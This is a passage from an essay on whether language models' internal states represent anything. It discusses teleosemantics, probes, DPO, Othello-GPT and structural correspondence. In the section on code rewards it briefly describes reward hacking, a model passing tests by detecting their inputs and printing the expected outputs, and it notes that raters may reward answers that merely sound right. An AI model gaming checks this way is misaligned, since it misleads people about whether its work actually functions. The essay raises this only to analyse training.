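Information and use still don't explain how a state could be wrong. Suppose a weaker model writes "The key next to the cabinets are" because one of its states took the value it usually takes for plural subjects. The state seems to have wrongly represented the subject as plural. But in this model, the state takes that value when the subject is plural or when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and the verb. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, then this state represents that either-or condition, and it wasn't wrong because the sentence about the key meets the condition.

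Landau and Keren give the example of a brain state that dogs usually cause. If a horse in poor light causes it too, a purely causal theory cannot explain why the state represents only dogs, rather than dogs or badly lit horses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Even when a dog is the cause, the state also correlates with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina. A model's state might likewise correlate with both a plural subject and the tokens that plural nouns usually contain. More examples would only help us measure these correlations more precisely. How the model uses the state doesn't settle what it represents either, because the state leads to "are" whether or not the subject is plural.

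The main answer is teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in different forms. On this view, a state represents what it has the function of tracking or helping the system respond to, and a history of selection gives it that function. In animals this history is mainly evolutionary, but training can play the same role in a language model. For example, states that tracked whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural helped the model predict verbs, so training strengthened them. If this explains why such a state exists, its function is to track the subject's grammatical number, and a plural value for a singular subject is an error.

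It isn't always clear what training selected for, though. When the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, tracking the nearest noun works as well as tracking the subject. Millière and Buckner cite research on models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were adjacent. These models still chose the right verb in new sentences with many words between them. Training had not favored tracking the subject over tracking the nearest noun, so the history of selection alone doesn't seem to determine which of the two the models' states represent.

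The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact duplicate of a person. According to classical teleosemantics, this Swampman's states represent nothing because he has no history, even though the original person's states do represent things. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but argues that they can acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. Shea's version suits language models better than one that requires evolution, because a model's states get their functions from learning.

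However, on this view content still depends on history, as the inherited meaning of words does, so no experiment on the model can detect it. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained model, the copy's states would represent nothing, at least at first.

### When the model gets the verb wrong

Millière and Buckner propose a further test to use once a theory has settled what a state is supposed to track. The researcher finds a sentence with a singular subject for which the model predicts a plural verb, and checks whether the probe classifies the activation as plural. If it does, the researcher shifts the activation until the probe classifies it as singular, leaving other information intact. If the model then predicts a singular verb, this is evidence that the state had misrepresented the subject, though further findings could overturn that conclusion.

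Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the weaker model's activation for the sentence about the key is (1, 2). The same probe reads this as plural with a probability of 0.73. One way to correct it is to change the activation in the direction that most quickly reduces the probe's loss, L:

new h = h − α∇L

The step size is α, and ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the activation. For this probe, ∇L is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, or (0.27, 0.73) − (1, 0) = (−0.73, 0.73). With a step size of 1, the new activation is (1.73, 1.27), and the probe's probability for singular is now 0.61. The two numbers still add up to 3, so the tense probe's prediction doesn't change. If the original state had misrepresented the subject, the model should now give "is" the higher probability.

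Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used this kind of correction on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They first trained probes to read from the network's internal states whether the verb should be singular or plural. For one upper-layer state, the probe was right 90% of the time on sentences where the network gave the correct verb form the higher probability, but only 62% of the time on sentences where it gave the wrong form the higher probability. They then corrected the network's states just after the subject, and the network became much better at predicting the correct verb form several words later.

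Giulianelli and colleagues also tested sentences with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. When the network went on to choose the wrong verb, the probes' accuracy fell below chance after that noun. This means the probes read the wrong grammatical number more often than the right one, as we would expect if the states misrepresented the subject. The researchers interpret the result as a loss of information, but if the information were simply missing, the probes should have been right about half the time.

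A wrong verb can have other causes, and the same test helps distinguish them. In the table, the subject is singular and the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

| Probe's reading | After shifting the state toward singular | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | The model prefers "is" | The state misrepresented the subject |
| Plural | The model still prefers "are" | The verb doesn't depend on this state, or later processing overrides it |
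| Singular | There is little to correct | Later layers misused correct information |
| About even | The model prefers "is" | The state carried too little information |

Baker and colleagues illustrate misuse with a person wearing prism glasses, which distort the view. At first the person reaches to the wrong side of an object, although their visual system still carries good information about where it is. The two tests for error differ on the last row. Harding counts a state as misrepresenting a property if correcting the state improves the output in an expected way. This seems to include a state that the probe reads as 50% singular. Millière and Buckner also require that the probe read the wrong value before the correction, so they would not count this state as an error about the subject.

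Not everyone thinks the conditions for representation should mention error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation can leave error out. The prism glasses example supports the first part of this argument, because good information can still lead to a bad action. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds an error condition redundant for its own purpose, which is to identify states that work like beliefs. But leaving error out of the tests doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because something must still determine that the state represents a plural subject rather than the either-or condition.

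### A description or an instruction?

A state can pass all of these tests without having a single definite content. Schiffman found the direction for number in late layers, at the last word of the prompt, by looking for an effect on the choice of verb. An activation's position along this direction might represent the subject as singular, or it might be more like an instruction to write a singular verb. An instruction can't be false, so it couldn't misrepresent the subject. Flipping the position would make the model write "are" in either case. Schiffman also found that the direction worked similarly across the six models, but this doesn't settle which it is, because the models could all have learned the same kind of instruction.

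The LSTM experiment is better evidence for a description, because Giulianelli and colleagues made their correction just after the subject, well before the verb. Sentences that separate the two possibilities could also help. After "The key that the guards", the next verb should be plural, as in "carry", but the model will later need a singular verb for "key". A state that still marked "key" as singular at this point couldn't just be an instruction about the next verb.

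Harding accepts that when two properties are closely correlated in the training data, and no intervention can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which one a state represents. Biologists have a similar problem with frogs. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey, but they still disagree about what its activity represents.

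The verdict also depends on the task. "Are" is an error if the task is to make the verb agree with the subject, but if the task were to imitate writers who match the verb to the nearest noun, "are" would be correct and Harding's correction would make the output worse. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. A researcher who showed that a state represents grammatical number for verb agreement would need a separate argument to show that it does so for translation. Harding specifies the task so that researchers can test claims about representation without first solving the grounding problem. Harding describes the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation.

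The training task is a less arbitrary choice, because training actually favored some predictions over others. A subject's number affects which verb form comes next, so training to predict the next token could plausibly give a state the function of tracking that number. It is less obvious that this training could give a state the function of tracking real keys, because keys affect the next token only through what people have written about them.

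## Can a model trained on text have states about the world?

A language model asked for the capital of Australia will probably answer "Canberra". Suppose a researcher finds an activation that carries this information and shows with an intervention that the model uses it. The activation might represent that Canberra is the capital, or that people tend to write "Canberra" after words like "the capital of Australia is". The model would give the same answer in either case.

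The difference between a state about the world and a state about what people write matters when people make mistakes. Many people believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and some have written this down. When a base model reaches such a sentence in training, "Sydney" is the correct prediction, although it is the wrong capital. A state that led to this prediction could be accurate about what people write but not about Australia.

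Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. Harnad's learner could only go from one dictionary entry to another, and a model can only go from one vector to another by arithmetic. The problem is how one of those vectors could be about a city unless someone outside the model interprets it that way. A state can carry information and affect the output but still be only about patterns in text.

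### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different things, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate.

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and a system's representations of kicking a ball |
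| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they say | A listener asks the speaker to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, looked up symptoms in its medical rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière take referential grounding as basic because each of the other kinds connects representations only to more representations. MYCIN's rules mention bacteria, but something else has to explain why the rules are about bacteria. Harnad's own solution has the same gap, because linking the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse doesn't explain what makes the image about horses. If the image is about horses because it resembles them, the resemblance connects it to the world, not the link between word and image. Coelho Mollo and Millière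 allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of inferences.

### Training for accuracy

In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

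The condition about information is easier to meet. If Australia had put its capital somewhere else, people would have written different sentences. Even word order can reflect the world, since people usually recount events in the order they happened. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that a model could refer to things only because human practices of referring have left traces in the relations between words.

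These connections are indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as one more link in the chain by which people learn about such things. The comparison isn't perfect, because someone who has never seen uranium has at least handled other metals. In a 2026 commentary, they grant that a model's complete dependence on other people's reports makes it substantially different from the biological case.

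The condition about function is harder to meet. To find a function that involves the world, they look to post-training. In their main example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the chosen answers more probable. If we leave out a constant that controls how far the model can move from its earlier behavior, the loss for one pair is

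loss = −ln(r₊ / (r₊ + r₋))

Here r₊ is the probability of the chosen answer divided by its probability before this training, and r₋ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at −ln(0.5), or 0.69. If training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of "Sydney" from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.5, and the loss falls to −ln(0.75), or 0.29.

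Over many such pairs, training favors internal states that help the model give true answers. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state that persists for this reason has the function of carrying information about the world. If the state then leads the model to say "Sydney", it has failed to perform that function. A model that makes many mistakes can therefore still have states about the world.

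Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model has content, since models get most of their abilities from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters, since some simple animals have states about their surroundings and a complex system could produce impressive output without such states.

This reply explains why a small amount of training could matter, but not how many of a model's states it affects. If no judge compared answers about medieval falconry, it is unclear how post-training could give a function to states that are only about falconry. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this kind of limit and restrict the claim to domains where the judges' preferences emphasized factual accuracy.

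### What prediction alone could select

They also argue, more tentatively, that next-token prediction can sometimes select for states about the world without any post-training, because storing facts about the world can be more efficient than memorizing sentences. Suppose there are 200 countries and 50 ways of stating a country's capital. A model that memorized every sentence would have to store 10,000 sentences, while one that stored the 200 capitals and the 50 sentence patterns would need only 250 items. There are usually far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so training favors states that track the situation.

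Their best evidence comes from models trained on the moves of a board game, which seem to track the board. They expect this to happen only in limited domains. In a game, the position and the rules determine which moves are legal. What someone writes about the capital of Australia depends on what they believe it is, so an efficient predictor would track writers' beliefs, including the false ones. It would need to track the actual capital only as far as this helped it predict those beliefs.

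Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model can also use examples in its prompt to learn a task that involves the world. They cite a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, in which a model was given color words paired with numerical codes for the colors and had to learn the pattern. The right code for "cyan" depends on what color cyan is, so the model might select suitable activations while processing the prompt. But this is selection in a looser sense, since the weights don't change and no state persists because it led to success. The model could also have learned the codes from text, where they often appear next to color names.

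### Butlin's medical chatbot

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots could share human concepts but that pure language models could not. He imagined a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. Its job would involve rashes and headaches, so it would need states about them to do the job well. GPT-3's function was only to continue text. Butlin thought that if GPT-3 correctly answered that Richard I was king of England before John, this was probably because it represented which sentences are common. Using GPT-3 to give medical advice wouldn't change its function, because that use played no part in how its developers shaped it.

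Butlin also explained how a chatbot that has never felt pain could have the concept of a headache. Someone who knows almost nothing about viruses can still think about viruses, partly because they would accept correction from experts. A chatbot could accept correction too. It could also have a state that occurs when users say they have a headache, and users who say this usually do have one.

Søgaard replies that pure language models also meet these conditions if we count the people who wrote the training text as experts, because training corrects a model whenever its predictions differ from their words. This reply undermines the contrast about deference, but it doesn't give a pure language model a medical function, which was Butlin's main reason for treating chatbots differently.

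### Two identical models

Søgaard's main objection to both views begins with a model, A, that is already so good at dialogue that post-training changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot, B, is identical to A. If only post-training can provide reference, B's words refer to things and A's do not. People then upload both models to a website, and others copy them until thousands of identical models are in circulation. Only those descended from B would understand language, which Søgaard finds absurd.

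One could answer that post-training counts only if it influences the model enough. Søgaard objects that there would then be two models that differ only at the hundredth decimal place of one weight out of a billion, and only one of them would understand language.

Like Swampman, a "Swamp LLM" would arise by chance, when a model's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would not be about anything, because without a history of selection there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. They agree with Shea that even brief training would begin to change this.

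In another of their cases, which is closer to Søgaard's, a model that has only been pre-trained happens to end up with the same weights as a post-trained model. They say it would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but not the content its twin gained in post-training. If prediction alone can sometimes provide content, then Søgaard's model A may have some too, and the difference between A and B is smaller than he suggests.

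Copying makes the objection more vivid but not stronger. A copy of B exists because of B's history, much as an animal's heart has its function because of its ancestors' hearts. It also isn't absurd in general for identical things to differ because of their history, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. The harder problem is that A and B would give the same answers through the same internal steps, so B's extra content could not explain any difference in behavior. At most, it could help explain why B has those states.

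Shea's reply is also less useful for language models than for Swampman, who would learn from experience. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so unless someone trained it, a Swamp LLM could answer questions for years without acquiring lasting states about anything.

### Truth or approval?

In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges rank answers only by how true they are, but they have to rely on their own beliefs about what is true. A judge who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will choose "Sydney", and DPO will then make that answer more probable, because the loss depends only on which answer the judge chose.

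Developers also train models to be helpful and harmless. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these standards involve the world too, because advice is helpful only if it works. But a rater may have to choose between two pieces of advice that no one has tried.

Well-informed raters approve of true answers, so a state that tracks truth and a state that tracks approval would earn the same rewards. This is another version of the disjunction problem. A defender could reply that a rater who looks up Australia's capital approves of "Canberra" because it is the capital, so the fact about Australia helps explain why the state persisted. But this reply works only for raters who check. If raters go by their impressions, training is more likely to select for what sounds right to them.

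Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that feedback based on human preferences will improve how well answers fit a conversation before it makes them more responsive to facts, but gives no experimental results. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that models directly represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct, rather than the world. Ruyant asks what a whole model represents, in the way that scientific models represent things, but the answer also seems to fit a state that persists because raters approve of its effects.

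In their commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models might track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to familiar human concepts. A state might track something like "claims that a hurried rater will accept", which is neither truth nor approval in general.

### Answers that a program can check

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding answers that a program can check, as Olmo 3's developers did in the last stage of its training in 2025. A wrong sum then gets no reward, however persuasive the explanation. For many questions, though, the program compares the answer with one that a person supplied. If that person thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the program would reward the same mistake.

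Code is a better case, because training can check a program by running it. Whether the program passes depends on what the computer does, which nobody needs to have written down. Bender and Koller's imaginary model lacked this evidence, because it was trained on Java programs but not on the results of running them. States that persist because they help a model write working code could plausibly be about how programs behave. But a model can pass a test by writing a program that recognizes the test's inputs and prints the expected outputs, and training would reward this just as much. Even if a model has states about how programs behave, that is little evidence about whether it has states about cities.

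Reynolds separates whether a state has content from whether a system can correct new errors. A model that runs its code, reads an error message and revises the code can correct a mistake it has just made. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, a model with fixed weights and no access to new information would keep answering "Canberra". On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the model's state could still be about Australia's capital, but it would now be wrong. Giving the model a search engine would help it avoid the error without necessarily changing what the state is about.

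### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model does not need a camera or a body to have states about the world, because training on text can give its states the right functions. They also argue that having a camera or a body is not enough, because whether the states have those functions depends on what the training selects for.

CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match images with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have any function beyond this matching. In SayCan, a 2022 robotic system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that the robot can carry out. The language model received no further training on whether the robot succeeded, so attaching it to a robot gave its states no new content.

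Their doubt about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their argument about prediction. A photograph of a dog on a beach and its caption have the dog and the beach in common, so tracking dogs would be an efficient way to match the two. If a text predictor can acquire states about a game board because they make prediction more efficient, it is not clear why CLIP couldn't acquire states about dogs because they make matching more efficient.

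Newer robots are better candidates for having states about the world. In their commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the examples of Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these models on images, language, the position of the robot's body, recorded movements and descriptions of tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that at least some of the models' states persist because those states help the robot bring about particular results in the world.

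Whether a model trained to control a robot has states about the world depends on how the training measures success. If the score is based on how closely the robot's movements match a recorded demonstration, the model is predicting recordings, much as a base model predicts text. If the score depends on whether a cup ends up on a shelf, success no longer depends on what anyone has written about cups. A sensor or an observer must still detect the cup, but an error in detecting it would be simpler than a rater's mistaken beliefs about Australia. A state selected in this way could well be about where the cup is, but this would not give the robot's other states content about capitals or elections.

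### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

Even the robot may not have representations, given the argument in Wu (2026). *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* asks how a physical system comes to have any representations at all. Wu argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents only once other parts of the system use that state as a guide. Having a function isn't enough, since hearts have functions but don't represent anything. Wu thinks that a system that uses a state as a guide already has representations, so teleosemantics doesn't explain how they first arise. Wu raises similar objections to several other theories and doesn't offer a replacement.

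If Wu is right, Coelho Mollo and Millière have to explain how a model began to use the information a state carries, as well as saying that training keeps the state because of that use. A defender could try to explain this without mentioning representation. At the start of training, the weights are random, and some activation happens to vary with the country the text is about. Responding to this activation reduces the loss, so training strengthens both the activation and the response. No step requires a state that was already about Australia.

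Wu would accept that training can produce states like this without any prior representation, but calls states that merely compress regularities in data "statistical encodings". For Wu, a representation must also affect the system in a way that depends on what the representation is about, and the system's own organization must treat a mismatch with the world as a failure. A language model may not meet this last condition, because the training software computes the loss and the model has no access to it. Teleosemantics doesn't require the system to recognize its failures. If a frog's state has the function of tracking flies, the frog misrepresents a pebble as a fly when it snaps at one, even if nothing in the frog registers the mistake.

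## Can the structure of internal states fix what they are about?

On the theories discussed so far, whether a robot's state is about a cup depends on how training produced that state. Other theories start from how a system's states are related to each other. A street map is useful because the points on it are arranged in the same way as the streets. Philosophers call such a match between two sets of relations a structural correspondence. Søgaard and Pavlick, among others, have argued that this kind of match could connect a model's internal states to the world. Conceptual role also consists of relations among internal items, but a structural correspondence requires those relations to match relations among things outside the system.

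### Three towns

Suppose Alder is 50 km from Birch and 50 km from Cedar, and Birch and Cedar are 60 km apart. A model has a two-number activation for each town. In the first arrangement below, the distances between the activations are 5, 5 and 6, so they match the distances between the towns at a scale of one unit to 10 km.

| Town | First arrangement | Reflected | Two labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
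| Alder | (0, 4) | (0, −4) | (0, 4) |
| Birch | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Cedar | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) |

The distances are the same in all three arrangements, so they don't determine whether a larger second number means "farther north" or "farther south", or which of the two lower points stands for Birch. They also don't determine whether the points stand for towns, because three cafés in Lima that are 500, 500 and 600 meters apart would match the distances equally well.

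If we can choose any relation we like, then any collection with the right number of members has a given structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) traces this objection back at least to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell. Theorists therefore rarely treat structural correspondence alone as enough for representation.

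A more detailed map can be matched to towns in fewer ways. If a thousand towns are scattered irregularly, swapping any two labels would change some of the distances, so only one pairing of points with towns would fit. But we must first assume that the points stand for those towns and that distance between activations stands for distance on the ground. Without those assumptions, the structure would fit a scale model of the region just as well as the region itself.

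### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment on structural correspondence in a language model used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of its 60 tokens named a square on the board, excluding the four center squares, which are filled from the start. The model was never given a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the model had memorized the games, they trained another copy without any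 games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. More powerful, nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. This changes which moves are legal. They compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's top predictions, and counted the missing and extra moves. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach,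 with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work after all if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75% to 99.6%. They could also change the model's predictions by adding a vector to its activations, with about 0.10 errors per case.

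Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out whether a disc is "mine" from its color, and its color from whether it is "mine". But "black" and "mine" are different contents, since a disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Li and colleagues found a correspondence between the model's internal states and the colors, and Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler one with the players. The simpler one is a better guide to how the model works, but since both correspondences existed, the choice between them depended on evidence about what was easy to read and change.

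### One map or many rules?

Othello has one rule for flipping discs, which applies everywhere on the board, but Othello-GPT seems to have learned many local rules instead. Millière and Buckner report that later work found a "bag of heuristics", in which the rules sometimes conflict but their combined effect is usually right.

In 2024, researchers traced one of these rules to a single neuron. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". It doesn't do the same for similar patterns elsewhere on the board. It also makes mistakes when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, but later layers usually correct them.

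Similarly, Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often settled on the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board correctly. Late in the game most squares are full, so a simple rule about empty squares and their neighbors may be enough to predict legal moves. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, so the model apparently used both the rule and the board representation.

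Local rules don't rule out a map, since people can draw an accurate map by combining reports from many villages. But they make it less clear which structure the model has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which structure models learn by looking at how they generalize. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few labeled games, and checked how it labeled others. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position. A model that generalizes by position should give those lists the same label, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different positions.

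The Othello models generalized more by which moves were legal next than by the board position. In another test, a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets was trained further to predict the forces between them. Its force predictions implied a law of gravity that did not resemble Newton's. A system can therefore predict a domain well without having learned the structure that scientists would use to describe it.

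The board-state finding has held up in newer tests. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models, ranging from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. After 20 million random games, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, although the rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with sudoku, in which a model filled in 98.4% of cells correctly on new puzzles. Its internal states seem to follow the groups of cells that sudoku's rules apply to, instead of having one feature per cell as in Othello. Interventions confirmed that the model used these states.

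*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions on Othello-GPT show a learned representation of the board that plays a role in prediction. It argues that calling this representation a "world model" does not justify any broader claim about understanding.

### Scrambled squares

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one model on two versions of Othello. The rules were the same, but the second version scrambled the tokens, so the token for A1 in one version might stand for F6 in the other. They then compared the directions that linear probes learned for the squares in the two versions.

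Before rotation, the directions looked unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03. A single rotation at each layer raised the cosine to 0.98, while the same procedure raised it to only 0.68 for random directions. Chawla and colleagues also gave the model a game in the ordinary tokens and rotated its activations partway through. The model then predicted the matching moves in the scrambled tokens almost perfectly.

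Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model learned an abstract structure that doesn't depend on particular tokens. Because of that independence, the structure doesn't determine which square a token names. Turning an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so if someone lost the key to the tokens, no number of random games could show whether a token named A1 or the opposite corner, H8. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists the link between tokens and squares among its "bridge principles" and describes it as a convention. Researchers supply this convention when they train and interpret the model.

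Yuan and Søgaard are more optimistic. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and present this result as a counterexample to the claims of Harnad and of Bender and Koller. But their alignment method maps one model's activations onto another's. Two models trained on the same lists of moves could learn matching layouts without either being connected to a board.

### Latitude, longitude and dates

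Othello is a small, closed world whose state follows entirely from the moves. Ordinary text is less orderly, but it also reflects relations among things. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for such relations in Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this work used linear probes to find features for latitude, longitude and particular historical periods. Williams describes how dates lined up in order along a direction in the activations, so a prompt about the French Revolution would fall between one about the fall of Rome and one about the Moon landing.

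Reading coordinates with a probe doesn't show that the model uses them. Williams discusses a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that tested whether two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, use such coordinates. They gave each model a city's name and moved the name's activation closer to, or farther from, the one their probe associated with the city's true latitude and longitude. The model then had to complete a sentence saying which country the city was in. Moving the activation away made the answers much worse, while moving it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because there was little room for improvement.

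This is good evidence that those two models used information about location. It doesn't show that Llama-2 uses the map that Gurnee and Tegmark found, because a similar direction could play a different role in another model.

### What it takes to use a match

Williams argues that a structural correspondence can give internal states their content only if the system exploits it, which involves two conditions. The first is that the system's processing must respond to the relations between internal states that make up the correspondence. If neurons differed slightly in color, for example, their shades might happen to match some pattern in the world. The shades wouldn't represent that pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

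The second condition is that success at some task must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one. The distances between a frog's brain states might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's processing might even respond to the distances between its brain states, but the asteroids have nothing to do with whether it catches a fly.

Place cells in a rat's brain meet both conditions. Each is most active when the rat is at a particular location, and cells for neighboring locations tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan, the brain uses the connections between these cells to find a short route to a goal. If the cells matched a different maze, the rat would take wrong turns, so their match with the maze it is in helps explain its success.

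In language models, the first condition is hard to test because most interventions change individual activations, not the relations between them. Williams finds a hint of what is needed in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They extracted a vector that a model added to its activation when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector pushed the model toward "Beijing" when it was about to write "China", and toward "Mogadishu" when it was about to write "Somalia". The model therefore seems to use the offset between a country's activation and its capital's. However, the intervention often raised the right city's rank without changing the answer, and it had no effect in 37% of cases.

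### Warsaw or Kraków?

The second condition is harder to meet for a model that works only with text. Williams gives the example of a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which found a modest match between the activations for color words in BERT and two similar models and a standard measure of how people perceive colors. But people also use words for similar colors in similar ways, so the models might be exploiting only the match with word use, with the match to perceived color as a side effect.

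Which match matters depends on what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard the news, a model that named Warsaw as the capital would correctly predict what people write but be wrong about Poland. The same can happen when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, chooses between these standards by looking at what the model was trained to do, so a base model succeeds when it predicts text well.

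A base model may still have states about things other than text. It might use a match between its internal states and the real capitals as a step toward predicting words, then adjust its answer when the writer seems to know little geography. Williams suggests testing this with cases where patterns of word use differ from the facts. For example, people often mention Nigeria together with Lagos, although its capital is Abuja. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the patterns of word use more closely, and see which change improves accuracy more. The relevant accuracy is that of text predictions for a base model, and that of answers for a model trained on ratings of truth.

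By this standard, the experiment on cities is incomplete. Both models had learned only to predict text, but Chen and colleagues scored them on whether their answers were true. The researchers also didn't compare how well the models' internal states matched real locations with how well they matched word use.

Williams's conditions deal with much of the problem of the three towns. If a model's success at giving directions depends on how far Alder is from Birch, the cafés in Lima are no longer candidates. The conditions are less helpful for Othello-GPT. It succeeds by producing tokens for legal moves, and turning the board by 180 degrees wouldn't change which tokens those are. Exploitation shows that the board's structure matters, but the task doesn't determine whether a state represents A1 or H8. For a rat, the physical presence of the maze settles this kind of question. For a model that answers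 questions, people would have to settle it, such as raters who reject a claim about Warsaw after checking the facts about that city.

### Do models converge on one reality?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become larger and more capable, their internal representations grow more alike because they approach the structure of a single underlying reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect versions of ideal forms. If the structure of these representations came mainly from each model's own quirks instead, separately trained models would probably organize things differently.

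Two models can have vectors of different lengths, so researchers can't usually compare them number by number. As Landau and Keren explain, the evidence for the hypothesis instead compares the similarities within each model:

1. Choose a set of items, such as photographs with captions.
2. Run each caption through a language model and each photograph through a vision model, so that every item has one vector in each.
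3. Within each model, calculate how similar every pair of items is, for example with the cosine.
4. Measure how well the two sets of similarities agree.

One way to carry out the last step is to compare nearest neighbors. If Nᶠ(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in one model, and Nᵍ(i) is the same for the other model, then

alignment = average over all items i of |Nᶠ(i) ∩ Nᵍ(i)| / k

Suppose k is 2, and the two items closest to "lemon" are "lime" and "banana" in the language model but "lime" and "tennis ball" in the vision model. The models share one of the two neighbors, so "lemon" scores 0.5. The alignment is the average of these scores over all items.

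Huh and colleagues found that alignment was higher for larger and better models, even between language models and image models. But the measure has the same limits as the distances among the three towns, which don't determine which way is north. Reflecting or rotating one model's vectors wouldn't change the score, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the two models' vectors have the same orientation.

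### Shared structure and chance

Some alignment also happens by chance, and this becomes more likely as models grow. Suppose we label ten pictures "indoors" or "outdoors", and a model's features are each on or off at random for each picture. The chance that a given feature matches our labels on all ten pictures is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A model with 512 such features would have 0.5 matches on average, and one with 2,560 would have 2.5. The larger model would seem to represent the distinction better, even though its features are unrelated to it.

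Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved in general that as models grow, so does the number of accidental correlations between their activations and whatever researchers are looking for. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, but some more modest alignment remained. They interpret it as convergence on local structures that are useful for particular tasks, a view they call "Aristotelian".

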